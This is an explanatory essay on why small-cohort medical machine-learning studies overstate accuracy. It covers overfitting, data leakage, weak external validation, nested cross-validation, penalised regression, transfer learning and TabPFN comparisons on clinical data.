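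Most studies in the same survey could have selected a model that scored well by chance. The median study developed eight models, one developed 64, and only two of the 36 developed a single model. With 40 test patients, the best of eight models that guessed by coin flip would average about 61% accuracy, compared with 50% for a single one. This gap of about 11 points is an upper limit on the inflation for eight similar models.

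Radiomics, which builds models from numerical features computed from scans, has the same problem. *Overlooked and underpowered*, by Zhong and colleagues, covers 116 radiomics studies that seven leading journals published in 2023. Fewer than a tenth justified their sample size. Only 12 models had enough patients under the strict requirement, and the median shortfall was 268 patients. Under a looser requirement, more than half still fell short, by a median of 100. Six of the models had a sample-size calculation done in advance, but five of those used power analysis, which estimates how many people a study needs to detect a difference between groups. The sixth used the method Riley and colleagues recommend for prediction models.

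A 2026 study by Kocak and colleagues in *European Radiology*, "Externally validated yet undertrained", looked only at radiomics models that had been externally validated. According to a summary in OC Academy's *Is Your AI Lying?* (2026), nearly 90% of them had fewer training patients than the minimum required, with a median shortfall of about 200.

These audits show that small cohorts are normal, even in good journals, but not that the scores are false. A badly overfitted model can still be reported honestly if its developers tested it properly and published a mediocre result.

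### Few tests at other hospitals

Developers test their models on somebody else's patients much more often in some fields than in others. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* (Menezes, Barbosa and Rodrigues, 2026) reviewed 278 studies published since 2016 and found that only about 4% (roughly 11) evaluated their models on an independent external cohort. It also found that the field depends heavily on existing datasets. If a hundred teams work on the same public collection and the best results get published, the winning methods may partly suit the quirks of that collection. No single team can remove this risk by keeping its own test set hidden.

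Research on detecting attention deficit hyperactivity disorder looks similar. Walle and Bargshady (2026), in *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)*, cite an earlier review in which 7% of prediction models had external validation and 67% had a high risk of bias, meaning flaws in design or analysis that could distort the result. In the 25 studies they reviewed themselves, cohorts ranged from 22 to 15,883 people. Models that combined several kinds of data at an early stage often had reported accuracies above 80%, but the studies differed too much in their data and testing for a fair comparison.

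External validation is more common in some other fields. In *Image-Based Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Malignant Transformation of Oral Potentially Malignant Disorders*, a review of models that predict which mouth lesions will turn cancerous, 7 of 16 studies had some form of external validation. Only one was prospective, meaning it recruited patients and followed them over time instead of using old records.

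*MRI radiomics of pancreatic tumours*, a systematic review of 78 studies, reports that 15 had external validation and about a quarter had no validation at all. None of the 78 tested someone else's published model on new patients. Opaque neural networks do not explain this weak testing, because the most common model was logistic regression and the review lists only one neural network. Choosing a simple type of model evidently did not lead researchers to check it more carefully. It also did not ensure that they explained it, as only 16 studies used any method to show which features drove the output.

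### Publication bias in lung nodule studies

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy of radiomics, deep learning, and hybrid AI*, pooled 22 studies of ground-glass nodules, which are hazy spots on a lung CT scan that may be invasive cancer. Surgeons remove much more of the lung when a tumour is invasive. The pooled AUROC was 0.89 for radiomics, 0.92 for deep learning and 0.94 for models that combined the two.

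The median test set had about 90 nodules. If half were invasive, a measured sensitivity of 91% would have a 95% interval from about 83% to 99%. The gap between deep learning and the combined models is much smaller than this uncertainty, and it was not statistically significant in the four studies that compared them directly. Many of the networks had millions of weights, but fewer than half the studies reported any standard precaution against overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights.

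Dong and colleagues looked for publication bias with a funnel plot, which plots each study's result against its size. Small studies should scatter widely and evenly on both sides of the large ones, so a gap on the unfavourable side suggests that poor results are missing. They found a significant gap for sensitivity but none for specificity. They estimated that four studies were missing and filled in plausible results for them, which lowered the pooled sensitivity from 88% to 85% and the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.91. That is a small correction compared with the 13 points in the worked example above. However, a funnel plot can't correct an error that large and small studies share, and it can't distinguish unpublished failures from small studies that overfitted, because both leave the same gap.

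The lung studies also do not follow the pattern described at the start of this section. AUROC was slightly higher in larger test sets (0.90) than in those with fewer than 150 nodules (0.88). The small studies had higher specificity (92% against 80%) and lower sensitivity (71% against 87%). Dong and colleagues read this as a sign that small studies had tuned their thresholds to their own patients. But a stricter threshold raises specificity and lowers sensitivity even without overfitting, and the similar AUROCs fit that explanation at least as well.

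The externally validated models did about as well as the rest, with an AUROC of 0.91 against 0.92. This offers limited reassurance because the review reports nine studies with external validation in one place and six in another, some of the external cohorts were later patients from the same setting, and no study tested its model outside Asia.

### Leakage and the covid models

Surveys have also counted outright errors. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected reports of data leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 scientific fields. The count includes only cases that someone had already found, so it can't be turned into a rate. *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic*, a 2026 review, lists the forms of leakage that recur in work with scans, including selecting features using data from all the patients. A less obvious form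 involves oversampling, in which developers with few sick patients create artificial ones by blending the measurements of real ones. If they do this before splitting the data, the training set contains blends of patients who later appear in the test set.

The best-known example of widespread failure is the research on models that diagnosed covid-19 or predicted its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. In 2021 Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed this research in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They found 2,212 studies from the first nine months of 2020, of which 415 passed the first screening and 62 passed a check on quality and documentation. They judged that none of the models in those 62 was of potential clinical use, because of flawed methods or biased data.

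Some of the flaws would have remained even with more patients from the same sources. Several teams used X-rays of children aged one to five as their comparison group, so a model could separate covid patients from the others by telling adults from young children. Others used public datasets that combined older public datasets under new names, so the same scan could end up in both the training and test data without the team knowing.

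Most of these models date from a few hurried months, and later work may be better. Still, *Creating strong predictive models in oncology* (2026), an essay by a researcher who has worked on radiomics, makes the same comparison for cancer imaging. By its count there are almost 8,000 papers on radiomics in oncology but very few clinical trials, and few of the models are in clinical use.

### What surveys can't settle

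A survey can show that smaller cohorts tend to have higher scores, but not why. Overfitting, unpublished failures and easier patients would each produce this pattern. Nested cross-validation would remove only overfitting. Addressing unpublished failures requires researchers to register studies in advance or journals to accept disappointing results, and addressing easier patients requires a broader mix of patients.

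Surveys also depend on what papers report. Tsegaye and colleagues could not check 19 of their 36 studies, and Roberts and colleagues excluded most of theirs for poor quality or documentation. A team that tried 200 models and reported one will look more careful than a team that reported all eight it tried. Leakage is even harder to find this way because researchers usually don't know their study has it and so don't mention it.

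A survey also can't show how much of one paper's score is false. In the worked example, the published scores of 50-patient studies average 85%, when the true average is 72%. But a particular study reporting 85% might have an unusually good method, an easy group of patients, or a data leak that raised its score by 30 points. To find out, somebody has to test the model again using that study's data.

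## Controlled re-analyses: the same data under stricter testing

In a controlled re-analysis, researchers reuse a dataset with the same type of model and change only how they test it. Most of these studies check for data leakage, which takes three main forms in diagnosis. Data from the same patient can appear in both the training and test sets when each patient supplied several recordings or images. Researchers can choose features using the diagnoses of the test patients. The inputs can also contain the diagnosis, as when a model for kidney disease is given the blood test that doctors use to define the disease.

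Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, measured the first two on three public Parkinson's datasets. They scored each model under a loose protocol, like those common in published papers, and under a strict one that kept the test patients' data out of every step of model-building. Their main model was an elastic net, a regression with a penalty that can shrink weights to zero.

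| | Voice | Home monitoring | Blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32 (24 with Parkinson's) | 42 (all with Parkinson's) | 59 (40 with Parkinson's) |
| Data | 195 recordings, 22 measurements each | 5,875 recordings, 16 measurements each, plus age and sex | 59 samples, 22,277 gene measurements each |
| Task | Parkinson's or healthy | Severity of symptoms | Parkinson's or healthy |
| Loose protocol | Random 70/30 split of recordings | Random folds of recordings | Choose 50 genes using all 59 diagnoses, then cross-validate |
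| Strict protocol | Five folds of people | Five folds of people | Choose 50 genes inside each training fold |
| Loose score | AUROC 0.892 | R² 0.105 | AUROC 0.998 |
| Strict score | AUROC 0.780 | R² −0.037 | AUROC 0.711 |

### The same patient on both sides of the split

Each person in the voice dataset made six or seven recordings that closely resemble one another. Under the loose protocol, nearly every test recording had another recording of the same person in the training set, so the model could score well by matching a voice to a person whose diagnosis it already had. Even a linear model can do this with so few people. By Cover's formula, if 32 people are assigned diagnoses by coin flip, a linear rule using 22 measurements can separate the two groups about 98% of the time.

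When Datta and Miranda Soberanis kept each person's recordings in the same fold, the AUROC fell from 0.892 to 0.780. But this stricter version also used a different number of folds and gave extra weight to the eight healthy people. They therefore reran both versions with the same weighting and number of folds, dividing the people in ten different ways, and the drop was larger, from 0.892 to 0.693. The 95% interval for the difference, 0.09 to 0.33, is wide partly because each fold of six or seven people includes only one or two healthy ones. The recordings probably do contain some sign of Parkinson's, but a much weaker one than the score of 0.892 implies.

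The home-monitoring model estimates how severe a patient's symptoms are. Its R² is the share of the variation in severity that it explains, so 0 is no better than giving everyone the average and a negative value is worse. With about 140 recordings per person, the R² was 0.105 when one person's recordings could appear in both the training and test sets, and −0.037 when they could not. The model tested under the stricter split relied mostly on age, which hardly changes between a person's recordings, so age helps to identify the person under the looser split.

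A random forest did even worse on new people, with an R² of −0.483, so the poor result doesn't come from the elastic net being too simple. Datta and Miranda Soberanis ran the forest only under the strict split. The loose split would probably have inflated the forest's score more than the elastic net's, because a forest can memorise individual patients much more easily.

Albzour (2026), in *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models*, ran the same kind of comparison on classifiers that tell leukaemia cells from normal blood cells. The data were the 10,661 training images in the public C-NMC 2019 collection, which show single cells from 73 people. Published papers that split these images at random report accuracies as high as 97.89%. Albzour used a network pre-trained on ordinary photographs to turn each image into 1,280 measurements, and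 fitted two classifiers to them. Their AUROCs were 0.920 and 0.916 with a random split of images, and 0.880 and 0.878 with a split by patient. The gap might be larger for a network trained directly on the cells, which could also memorise how the laboratory had stained a patient's sample, but Albzour did not test this.

The two classifiers' AUROCs fell further, to 0.744 and 0.781, when Albzour applied them to 28 more patients from the same collection. These drops were about 3.5 and 2.5 times as large as those from splitting by patient, though some of the decline may be chance, since 28 patients is a small group. The best network, which Albzour did train on the cells, reached an AUROC of 0.882 and an accuracy of about 82% on these patients.

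A random split inflates the score more when one patient's records are more alike. Ullah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition*, studied photographs of the back of the eye, where a random split can put a patient's left eye in the training set and the right eye in the test set. On the same 362 test eyes, a model trained on data that included the fellow eyes had an average AUROC of 0.925, against 0.913 for a model trained without them. The gap is small, probably because a patient's two eyes are the same age and photographed with the same camera but often don't have the same disease. Neighbouring slices of one brain scan are almost identical, and Ullah and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on Alzheimer's and Parkinson's scans in which splitting slices at random inflated accuracy by 29% to 55%.

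### Features chosen with the test patients' diagnoses

The Parkinson's blood dataset has one sample per person, so nobody can appear in both the training and test sets. The risk comes from having 22,277 measurements for 59 people. Even if no gene had anything to do with Parkinson's, about 22 of them would differ between patients and healthy people by a margin that chance produces once in a thousand tries. A researcher who ranks the genes on all 59 people and keeps the best 50 will pick up many of these chance differences, and cross-validation afterwards can't expose them, as in the noise simulations by Vabalas and colleagues.

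Datta and Miranda Soberanis ranked the genes this way and got an AUROC of 0.998, which would suggest a nearly perfect blood test. Ranking the genes separately within each training fold lowered it to 0.711. The same change lowered the random forest's AUROC from 0.963 to 0.747. Choosing genes by diagnosis within the training folds still helped, because an elastic net using genes chosen without the diagnoses did no better than guessing.

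Choosing genes by how much their activity varied from person to person gave an AUROC of 0.502 when done on all 59 people and 0.518 when done inside the cross-validation folds, so there was no inflation. This ranking doesn't use the diagnoses, so it can't favour genes that happen to match those of the test patients.

The explanation is sound, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. With 1,000 genes chosen this way, the elastic net's penalty shrank every weight to zero, so the model gave everyone the same risk. A model that does this scores 0.5 however its genes are chosen. A random forest on 1,000 high-variance genes reached 0.844 under the strict protocol, but Datta and Miranda Soberanis did not repeat that test with genes chosen from the whole cohort. Korkmaz's *bioLeak* (2026) cites work by Moscovich and Rosset showing that preprocessing without labels can also bias cross-validation.

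The bias is usually small in ordinary tables of data. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) compared clean and leaky versions of the same analysis on 2,047 datasets. Steps such as scaling the measurements before splitting the data changed the AUROC by less than 0.005. Choosing a model by its score on the test set added 0.040, and reporting the best result from several random seeds added 0.045. But half of these datasets had more than about 1,900 rows, so the comparison is weak evidence about a dataset of 59 people with 22,277 measurements each.

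### Inputs that contain the diagnosis

Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease largely from creatinine in the blood, a filtration rate estimated from it, and albumin in the urine. In *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction*, Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar (2026) reviewed 19 studies for leakage. They define direct leakage as using these diagnostic measures as inputs, proxy leakage as using inputs that closely track them, such as urea in the blood, and temporal leakage as using information recorded after the diagnosis, such as dialysis. They found no temporal leakage, but most of the datasets record each patient only once and have no dates to check.

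Hossain and colleagues then trained four models with and without such inputs. Without them, accuracy ranged from 92.5% to 97.5%. With the proxies, all four models reached 97.5%, and with the diagnostic criteria they reached between 98.75% and 100%. These figures are all multiples of 1.25 points, which fits a test set of 80 people. With a test set of that size, adding the diagnostic criteria let the model that had been most accurate without such inputs classify one more person correctly, and the least accurate six more.

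The review's comparison across studies gives a larger difference. The 14 studies with high leakage averaged 95.5% accuracy, compared with 80.2% for the five with little or none. But eight of the 14 used the same public collection of 400 records, and none of the five did, so the gap combines the effects of leakage and an easy dataset.

A model with this kind of leakage need not be overfitted, and its score could hold up at another hospital whose records also list creatinine. But it repeats a diagnosis the doctor could already make from the blood test. Whether an input counts as leakage therefore depends on the model's purpose. Creatinine would be a reasonable input for forecasting which kidney patients will need dialysis, but not for detecting kidney disease in people who have not had the test.

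### When leakage hardly changes the score

Yang and Zhao (2026), in *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification*, re-analysed the same 400 records. They compared 81 pipelines, each combining a classifier, a feature set and a way of handling missing values. They fitted every preprocessing step, including feature selection, inside the training folds in the controlled version, and once on all the records before cross-validation in the leaky version.

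Mean accuracy changed by less than 0.006, though some individual pipelines changed by more than 0.01. The leaky version also ranked a different pipeline first, although the leading pipelines differed by less than their scores varied from fold to fold.

One reason for the small effect is that the best pipelines were already about 99% accurate, so leakage could hardly inflate their scores. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), a benchmark on several tabular datasets, reports the same ceiling effect. Leaky feature selection added about five points of AUROC on two small datasets and almost nothing on a breast cancer dataset. The number of candidate features also matters, because selecting eight of 24 features, as Yang and Zhao did, leaves far less room for chance findings than selecting 50 of 22,277 genes.

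### The guard, step by step

The following procedure prevents the first two forms of leakage. In the memory clinic example, 80 people have now made ten recordings each.

1. Split by patient. The clinic removes duplicate records and then divides the 80 people, not the 800 recordings, into five outer folds of 16. If it repeats the cross-validation, it should check that the folds really change. GroupKFold, a widely used Python tool, assigns people to folds by a fixed rule. When Datta and Miranda Soberanis shuffled the rows ten times, they got the same folds ten times.

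2. Do all preprocessing and selection inside the training folds. The clinic sets one outer fold aside and works on the other 64 people. From them alone it learns how to fill in missing values, how to scale the measurements and which ones to keep. It then applies these choices unchanged to the 16 test people.

3. Tune in an inner loop. The clinic divides the 64 people into four inner folds of 16. For each candidate setting it trains on 48 people and scores the other 16, four times over, repeating the preprocessing each time. It keeps the setting with the best average, refits the model on all 64 and scores the outer fold once. Then it does the same for the other four outer folds. With ten candidate settings this takes 5 × (10 × 4 + 1), or 205, fitted models. The average of the five outer scores estimates how well the whole procedure works, since each outer fold may end up with a different setting.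 To get the model it will actually use, the clinic runs the inner loop once more on all 80 people.

4. Report uncertainty in a way that allows for overlapping folds. Any two of the five training sets share 48 of their 64 people, so their scores are not independent results. A standard correction, from Nadeau and Bengio, takes the variance of the average score to be $s^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the fold scores and $J$ is their number. With ten repeats of five folds, the bracket is 1/50 + 16/64 = 0.27, while the uncorrected value is 0.02. The honest standard error is therefore about 3.7 times as large. An alternative is to bootstrap whole patients. Albzour did this for the best leukaemia network and got an interval from 0.77 to 0.93, because 1,867 test images came from only 28 people.

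5. Open the final test set once. A developer with enough patients sets some aside before step 1 and scores them only after fixing every choice. The clinic is too small for this and, following Riley and colleagues' advice, should rely on the outer folds.

Yang and Zhao's results show what steps 3 and 5 prevent. Their inner loop chose among 54 pipelines and picked nine different ones across 15 outer folds. The chosen pipelines averaged 99.4% accuracy in the inner loop and 98.5% in the outer folds. Yang and Zhao also held back 120 records. They could have reported 100% by picking the pipeline that scored best on these, whereas the finalists they had fixed beforehand scored between 97.5% and 100%. They acknowledge that an earlier version of their analysis had already used the 120 records, so this test set was not completely fresh.

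### Software that checks for leakage

Most of these rules are more than a decade old, and researchers still break them. Roth (2026), in *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows*, cites a count of 648 published papers with leakage in 30 fields by mid-2024. Roth's software blocks training on data that has not gone through its splitting step, and it blocks a second attempt to score the final test set. A user can get around this by starting a new session and splitting again. Roth has not yet tested whether the software reduces mistakes in practice.

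Other tools look for leakage in finished code. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) describes an extension for a popular code editor that searches data-analysis notebooks for leakage and suggests corrections. Roth reports that the method such tools build on detected three common types of leakage with 92.9% accuracy. These tools analyze code, so they can't detect that a column called "medication" lists a drug that doctors prescribe only after the diagnosis.

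Korkmaz's R package, bioLeak, also examines the data. It searches for near-duplicate records and for single inputs that predict the outcome too well, and it can keep patients, laboratory batches or whole studies together when splitting. In one test, Korkmaz added three leaky inputs, including a noisy copy of the outcome, to gene data from 2,015 ovarian cancer samples, and the AUROC rose from 0.717 to 0.810. The check on single inputs missed the noisy copy, which scored 0.54 against a threshold of 0.9, but a joint test of all the inputs flagged the data.

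### Faults shared by the whole dataset

All five steps compare people within one dataset, so they miss faults that affect every fold, such as wrong labels. The eye collection that Ullah and colleagues used has diagnoses for each patient, and many researchers copy them onto both eyes. In 53% of the cases where a patient had one of the diseases, only one eye had it. Training on copied labels gave an average AUROC of 0.884, compared with 0.911 for labels recovered for each eye from the doctors' notes. Copying the labels lowered the score by more than the fellow-eye leakage had raised it, and splitting by patient does not correct this error.

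In the kidney dataset, records of people with kidney disease were missing 3.6 of the 24 entries on average, compared with 0.7 for people without it. Yang and Zhao trained models only on which entries were blank, without any test results, and these models reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88. The pattern exists in every fold, so models that use it score higher even under perfect nested cross-validation. That advantage could disappear at a hospital that orders tests differently.

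The problem with the Parkinson's blood data is recruitment. Of the 59 samples, 36 came from enrolment groups with both patients and healthy people. The other 23 came from groups with only one or the other, and 22 of those 23 people had Parkinson's. A model could therefore do well by recognising the enrolment group, perhaps from the way a laboratory had handled the samples. To check whether gene activity differed between the groups for reasons other than the disease, Datta and Miranda Soberanis looked only at the 40 patients. A model could still tell which group a patient came from, with an AUROC of 0.906. They then tested diagnosis on only the 36 samples from mixed groups and got an AUROC of 0.838, so the genes probably do carry information about Parkinson's, although the interval runs from 0.63 to 1.00. The dataset has no field for enrolment group, so they could run these checks only because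 the names of the raw data files happened to include an enrolment code.

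## Comparisons of methods for learning from few patients

A strict test measures overfitting but doesn't reduce it. To build a better model from the same few patients, developers can limit the size of its weights, add altered copies of the images, or start from a network already trained on other data.

### Penalties on large weights

The elastic net, which Datta and Miranda Soberanis used on the Parkinson's data, picks the weights that make this total as small as possible:

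$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\Big]+\lambda\Big[\alpha\sum_{j=1}^{m}|b_j|+\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{m}b_j^2\Big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of patients, $m$ the number of measurements and $p_i$ the predicted risk for patient $i$. The label $y_i$ is 1 if that patient is sick and 0 if not. The first part measures how badly the predicted risks fit the diagnoses. A sick patient contributes 0.22 if the model predicted a risk of 80%, and 2.30 if it predicted 10%. If the model were fitted using only this part, the clinic's 500 weights could grow without limit.

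The second part penalizes large weights. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, splits it between two terms. The lasso penalty, the sum of the weights' absolute values, can remove measurements from the model. In the simplest case, a linear regression on uncorrelated measurements, a lasso penalty with $\lambda$ = 0.1 moves every weight 0.1 closer to zero and sets any weight smaller than 0.1 to zero, so 0.50 becomes 0.40 and 0.08 becomes zero. The ridge penalty, the sum of the squared weights, instead divides every weight by 1.1, so the two weights become 0.45 and 0.07 and both measurements stay in the model.

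The ridge penalty is useful when measurements are similar, as the number of pauses and the total length of pauses are. Suppose two measurements are identical and together need a weight of 0.6. The lasso penalty is the same however the model divides this weight, so which measurement the model keeps is arbitrary and can change from one sample of patients to the next. The ridge penalty depends on the sum of the squared weights, which is 0.36 if one measurement takes all the weight and 0.18 if the two share it equally, so the model tends to share it.

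A ridge penalty has the same effect as assuming, before seeing any patient data, that the weights come from a bell curve centred on zero. This makes a model built from few patients more stable, but somewhat less accurate if a few measurements really do have large effects. The developer also has to choose $\lambda$ using the same 80 patients, and Riley and colleagues warn that this choice is unreliable in a small cohort.

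### Altered copies and borrowed networks

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as rotated, brighter or noisier versions, with the same label. A cancerous mole is still cancerous when the photograph is upside down, but a network trained on 80 photographs may not learn this unless the training set includes both versions. Augmentation can therefore stop a network from relying on irrelevant details such as the angle of the camera. It adds no information about how the disease varies between patients, and poorly chosen alterations can do harm. For example, mirroring a chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side.

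A more elaborate form of data augmentation uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes artificial images, another learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. The artificial images still derive from the same few patients, so they can't add examples of a form of the disease that none of those patients had.

Transfer learning brings in information from outside the cohort. Developers take a network already trained on a large collection, often the 1.2 million everyday photographs in ImageNet, and adapt it to the medical task. If they freeze the network, they keep its weights fixed and train only a small classifier on its output. Albzour's network produced 1,280 measurements per image, so a logistic regression on them has 1,281 weights to fit instead of millions. Fine-tuning also adjusts the network's weights, starting from their pre-trained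 values. It can fit the new task better, but it is more prone to overfitting when the cohort is small.

*Tackling the small data problem in medical image classification with artificial intelligence* (Piffer, Ubaldi and colleagues, 2024) reviews 77 studies whose developers described their image sets as small. Of these studies, 75% used transfer learning, 69% used basic augmentation and 14% used generative adversarial networks. Only four explicitly reported external validation, although 53 claimed that their model could be clinically useful. The review covers papers up to July 2022, so it misses most of the recent work with networks pre-trained on medical scans.

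The "small" sets ranged from 16 samples to 299,000, because developers judged size relative to the network they were training. Studies that used augmentation had a significantly higher AUROC, but the studies covered different diseases and kinds of image, so this is weak evidence that augmentation caused the difference. Piffer and colleagues also describe a popular way to enlarge a set: cutting each three-dimensional scan into slices, which turns a few dozen patients into thousands of images. They present this as enriching the data, but it inflates the score unless developers keep all of a patient's slices on the same side of the train-test split.

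### TabPFN and its artificial tables

Tabular foundation models are pre-trained on artificial tables, because large collections of photographs don't help with a table of blood tests and hospital records are hard to share. The best known is TabPFN, from the German company Prior Labs.

Pre-training starts with a program that invents a random causal model, a set of rules by which some variables influence others. As *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (2025) explains, the program then samples a training table from that model. For example, one variable might raise a second, and the second plus some random noise might decide the label. The computer gives the network the rows with their labels, except for some rows whose labels it holds back, and the network outputs a probability for each missing label. The computer adjusts the weights to improve these probabilities and moves on to another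 invented table, repeating this for millions of tables. Pham, Nguyen Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction*, give the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,D)}\left[-\ln q_\theta(y\mid x,D)\right]$$

$D$ is the set of labelled rows, $x$ is the row to predict, $y$ is its true label and $q_\theta$ is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to that label. The loss is the same measure of fit as in the first part of the elastic net, averaged over invented tables instead of patients. A network that minimised it perfectly would give the best possible prediction, on average, for any table the program could produce. The invented tables therefore encode assumptions, as the bell curve does in the ridge penalty, but much richer ones, including curved relationships and interactions.

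To use TabPFN, the memory clinic would load its 80 labelled rows together with the row of a new patient. The network produces a risk in a single pass, without changing any of its weights. In the version described in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the last step scores how relevant each labelled row is to the new one and averages the labels, weighted by those scores. If the sick patients account for 70% of the total score, the output is a risk of 70%.

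TabPFN needs little or no tuning, so little or none of a small cohort's data has to be used for it. Selecting measurements using all 80 diagnoses would still inflate its score, as it would a regression's. Prior Labs lists the tested range of TabPFN-3 as up to a million rows with 200 columns, or up to 1,000 rows with 20,000 columns. The 22,277 gene measurements in the Parkinson's blood data slightly exceed that range.

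### TabPFN against established methods

In *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026) compared TabPFN-2.5 with twelve established methods on twelve clinical tasks, such as detecting amyloidosis of the heart and predicting survival after bowel cancer. The cohorts ranged from 788 to 139,528 patients. The team tuned every method over 50 settings, trained it 100 times on bootstrap samples of 70% of the patients and tested it on the other 30%. TabPFN had a higher AUROC than the best established method on two tasks and a lower one on ten. Most differences were within 0.02, and TabPFN typically took 5.5 times as long to run.

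The comparison method on each task was whichever of the twelve scored highest on the test patients, a choice no clinic could make in advance. This favours the established methods, though probably not by much, because boosted trees were the best of them on eleven of the twelve tasks. The bootstrap resampled only the training patients, so the reported intervals don't show whether the ranking would hold with different test patients. Of the 21 earlier papers that Shaktah and colleagues cite, seven favoured TabPFN, seven favoured other methods and seven had mixed results.

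The evidence for TabPFN and similar networks is more favourable on very small tables. Van Leeuwen and van Erp reported in *When Data Is Scarce* (ICML 2026) that these networks performed better than regression and tree methods on tables of fewer than 500 rows from TabArena, a general benchmark. In their simulations, the networks were competitive even with regression models that had the correct form and strong, accurate assumptions about the weights.

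The two findings are compatible, and cohort size probably explains most of the difference. Training sets in the clinical benchmark ranged from about 550 patients to as many as 70,000. Assumptions built in by pre-training help most when there is little data, and boosted trees can learn the same patterns directly once there are enough patients. Pham and colleagues saw this within clinical data, where TabPFN-type models did well on small cohorts, but their relative performance fell as the cohort and the variety of measurements grew and the outcome became rarer.

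Some of the losses on large cohorts occur because developers often save memory by showing the network only the patients most similar to the new one. If 2% of patients have the outcome, 100 similar patients will typically include about two who do, and irrelevant measurements can make the wrong patients look similar. Pham and colleagues used the outcomes to train a better measure of similarity, which improved a score that emphasises rare cases by up to 12% when the outcome was extremely rare.

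The methods chosen for comparison also differed. A mean over many general datasets can favour TabPFN even if a well-tuned boosting program would do better on most clinical ones. The clinical benchmark also replaced missing numbers with −9, which a tree can isolate with one split but which may hurt the predictions of a network that treats the values as a smooth scale. Hospital tables contain many codes and categories, and *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, by mindfulmodeler, gives a rule of thumb from another benchmark that boosted trees are the better choice for fairly small tables with many categorical columns.

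The advantage can hold on clinical data. In *An Evaluation of Pretrained Generative Models for Augmenting Small Health Data*, El Emam (2026) cut 13 health datasets down to 50 and 350 training records and tested on 10,000 others. TabPFN had a significantly higher AUROC than LightGBM boosting and than language models adapted to tables. The study did not include logistic regression, though a penalised regression would be the obvious method to compare with 50 patients. The tables also had only 6 to 20 variables, so the result may not carry over to the memory clinic's 500 variables.

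El Emam also added artificial patients from seven generators to the training data. For TabPFN, repeating randomly chosen real patients worked about as well. Repeated rows contain no new information, so any gain must come from how the network handles a longer table. A longer table may make the network rely more on the data and less on its built-in assumptions.

*Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease using TabPFN* reports a mean AUROC of 0.82 for TabPFN, 0.79 for a random forest and 0.73 for logistic regression. Each method's scores varied between folds by 0.05 to 0.10, as much as the methods differed from one another, so this small comparison settles little about which method is best.

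*Screening for Cough Variant Asthma Using the TabPFN Model* compares TabPFN with XGBoost, a popular boosting program, on a form of asthma whose main symptom is a cough. TabPFN's AUROC was well above XGBoost's on internal test patients (0.96 against 0.89) and on later patients (0.93 against 0.85). XGBoost's AUROC of 0.999 on its own training patients looks like severe overfitting, yet it scored higher than TabPFN in the external cohort from another hospital (0.91 against 0.86). The intervals for the external scores overlapped widely, and the reported percentages fit a cohort of 78 people, 35 of them with the condition.

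### Liver scarring in three countries

Doctors often screen for advanced liver scarring (fibrosis) with FIB-4, a score simple enough to work out on a pocket calculator:

$$\text{FIB-4}=\frac{\text{age}\times\text{AST}}{\text{platelets}\times\sqrt{\text{ALT}}}$$

The FIB-4 score estimates liver fibrosis from age, platelet count and blood levels of two liver enzymes, AST and ALT. A 53-year-old with an AST of 55, an ALT of 78 and a platelet count of 202 scores 1.63, above the usual cut-off of 1.3. In *Machine-Learning-Enhanced Non-Invasive Testing for MASLD Fibrosis*, Angelakis, De Vito and colleagues (2026) tested whether machine learning could improve on this score using the same four variables in people with fatty liver disease. They trained TabPFN and a tiny neural network with 354 weights on 486 Chinese patients, then tested both on 147 Malaysian and 97 Indian patients. The diagnoses came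 from biopsies.

| AUROC (95% interval) | Malaysia | India |
|---|---|---|
| FIB-4 | 0.85 (0.77–0.92) | 0.63 (0.49–0.74) |
| TabPFN, 7.2 million weights | 0.81 (0.72–0.89) | 0.69 (0.57–0.80) |
| Small network, 354 weights | 0.83 (0.74–0.90) | 0.70 (0.59–0.80) |

The paper's headline figures, by contrast, put the small network first in both countries. They are AUROCs calculated at a single cut-off, which amounts to averaging sensitivity and specificity, so they depend heavily on the cut-off. With the cut-off at 50% risk, TabPFN detected 14 of the 31 Malaysians with advanced fibrosis and the small network detected 25, partly because the team had trained the small network with extra weight on the sick patients. A lower cut-off would have raised TabPFN's sensitivity without retraining.

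The intervals are too wide to rank the three methods in either country. All three did worse in India than in China, by 0.22 for FIB-4, 0.12 for TabPFN and 0.13 for the small network, and these drops are larger than any gap between methods. FIB-4 is a fixed formula that learned nothing from the Chinese patients, so overfitting to them can't explain why it did worse in India. The Indian patients were probably harder to classify from these blood tests, and a better way of learning from the Chinese cohort could not have changed that.

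### What pre-training cannot supply

Pre-training on photographs or synthetic tables can't make a cohort representative. If the memory clinic recorded its healthy volunteers in a quieter room than its patients, that difference would be in the 80 rows it gave to TabPFN, and the network, like any other model, could use it to separate the groups. Pre-training also wouldn't add patient groups missing from the cohort, such as people who speak another language.

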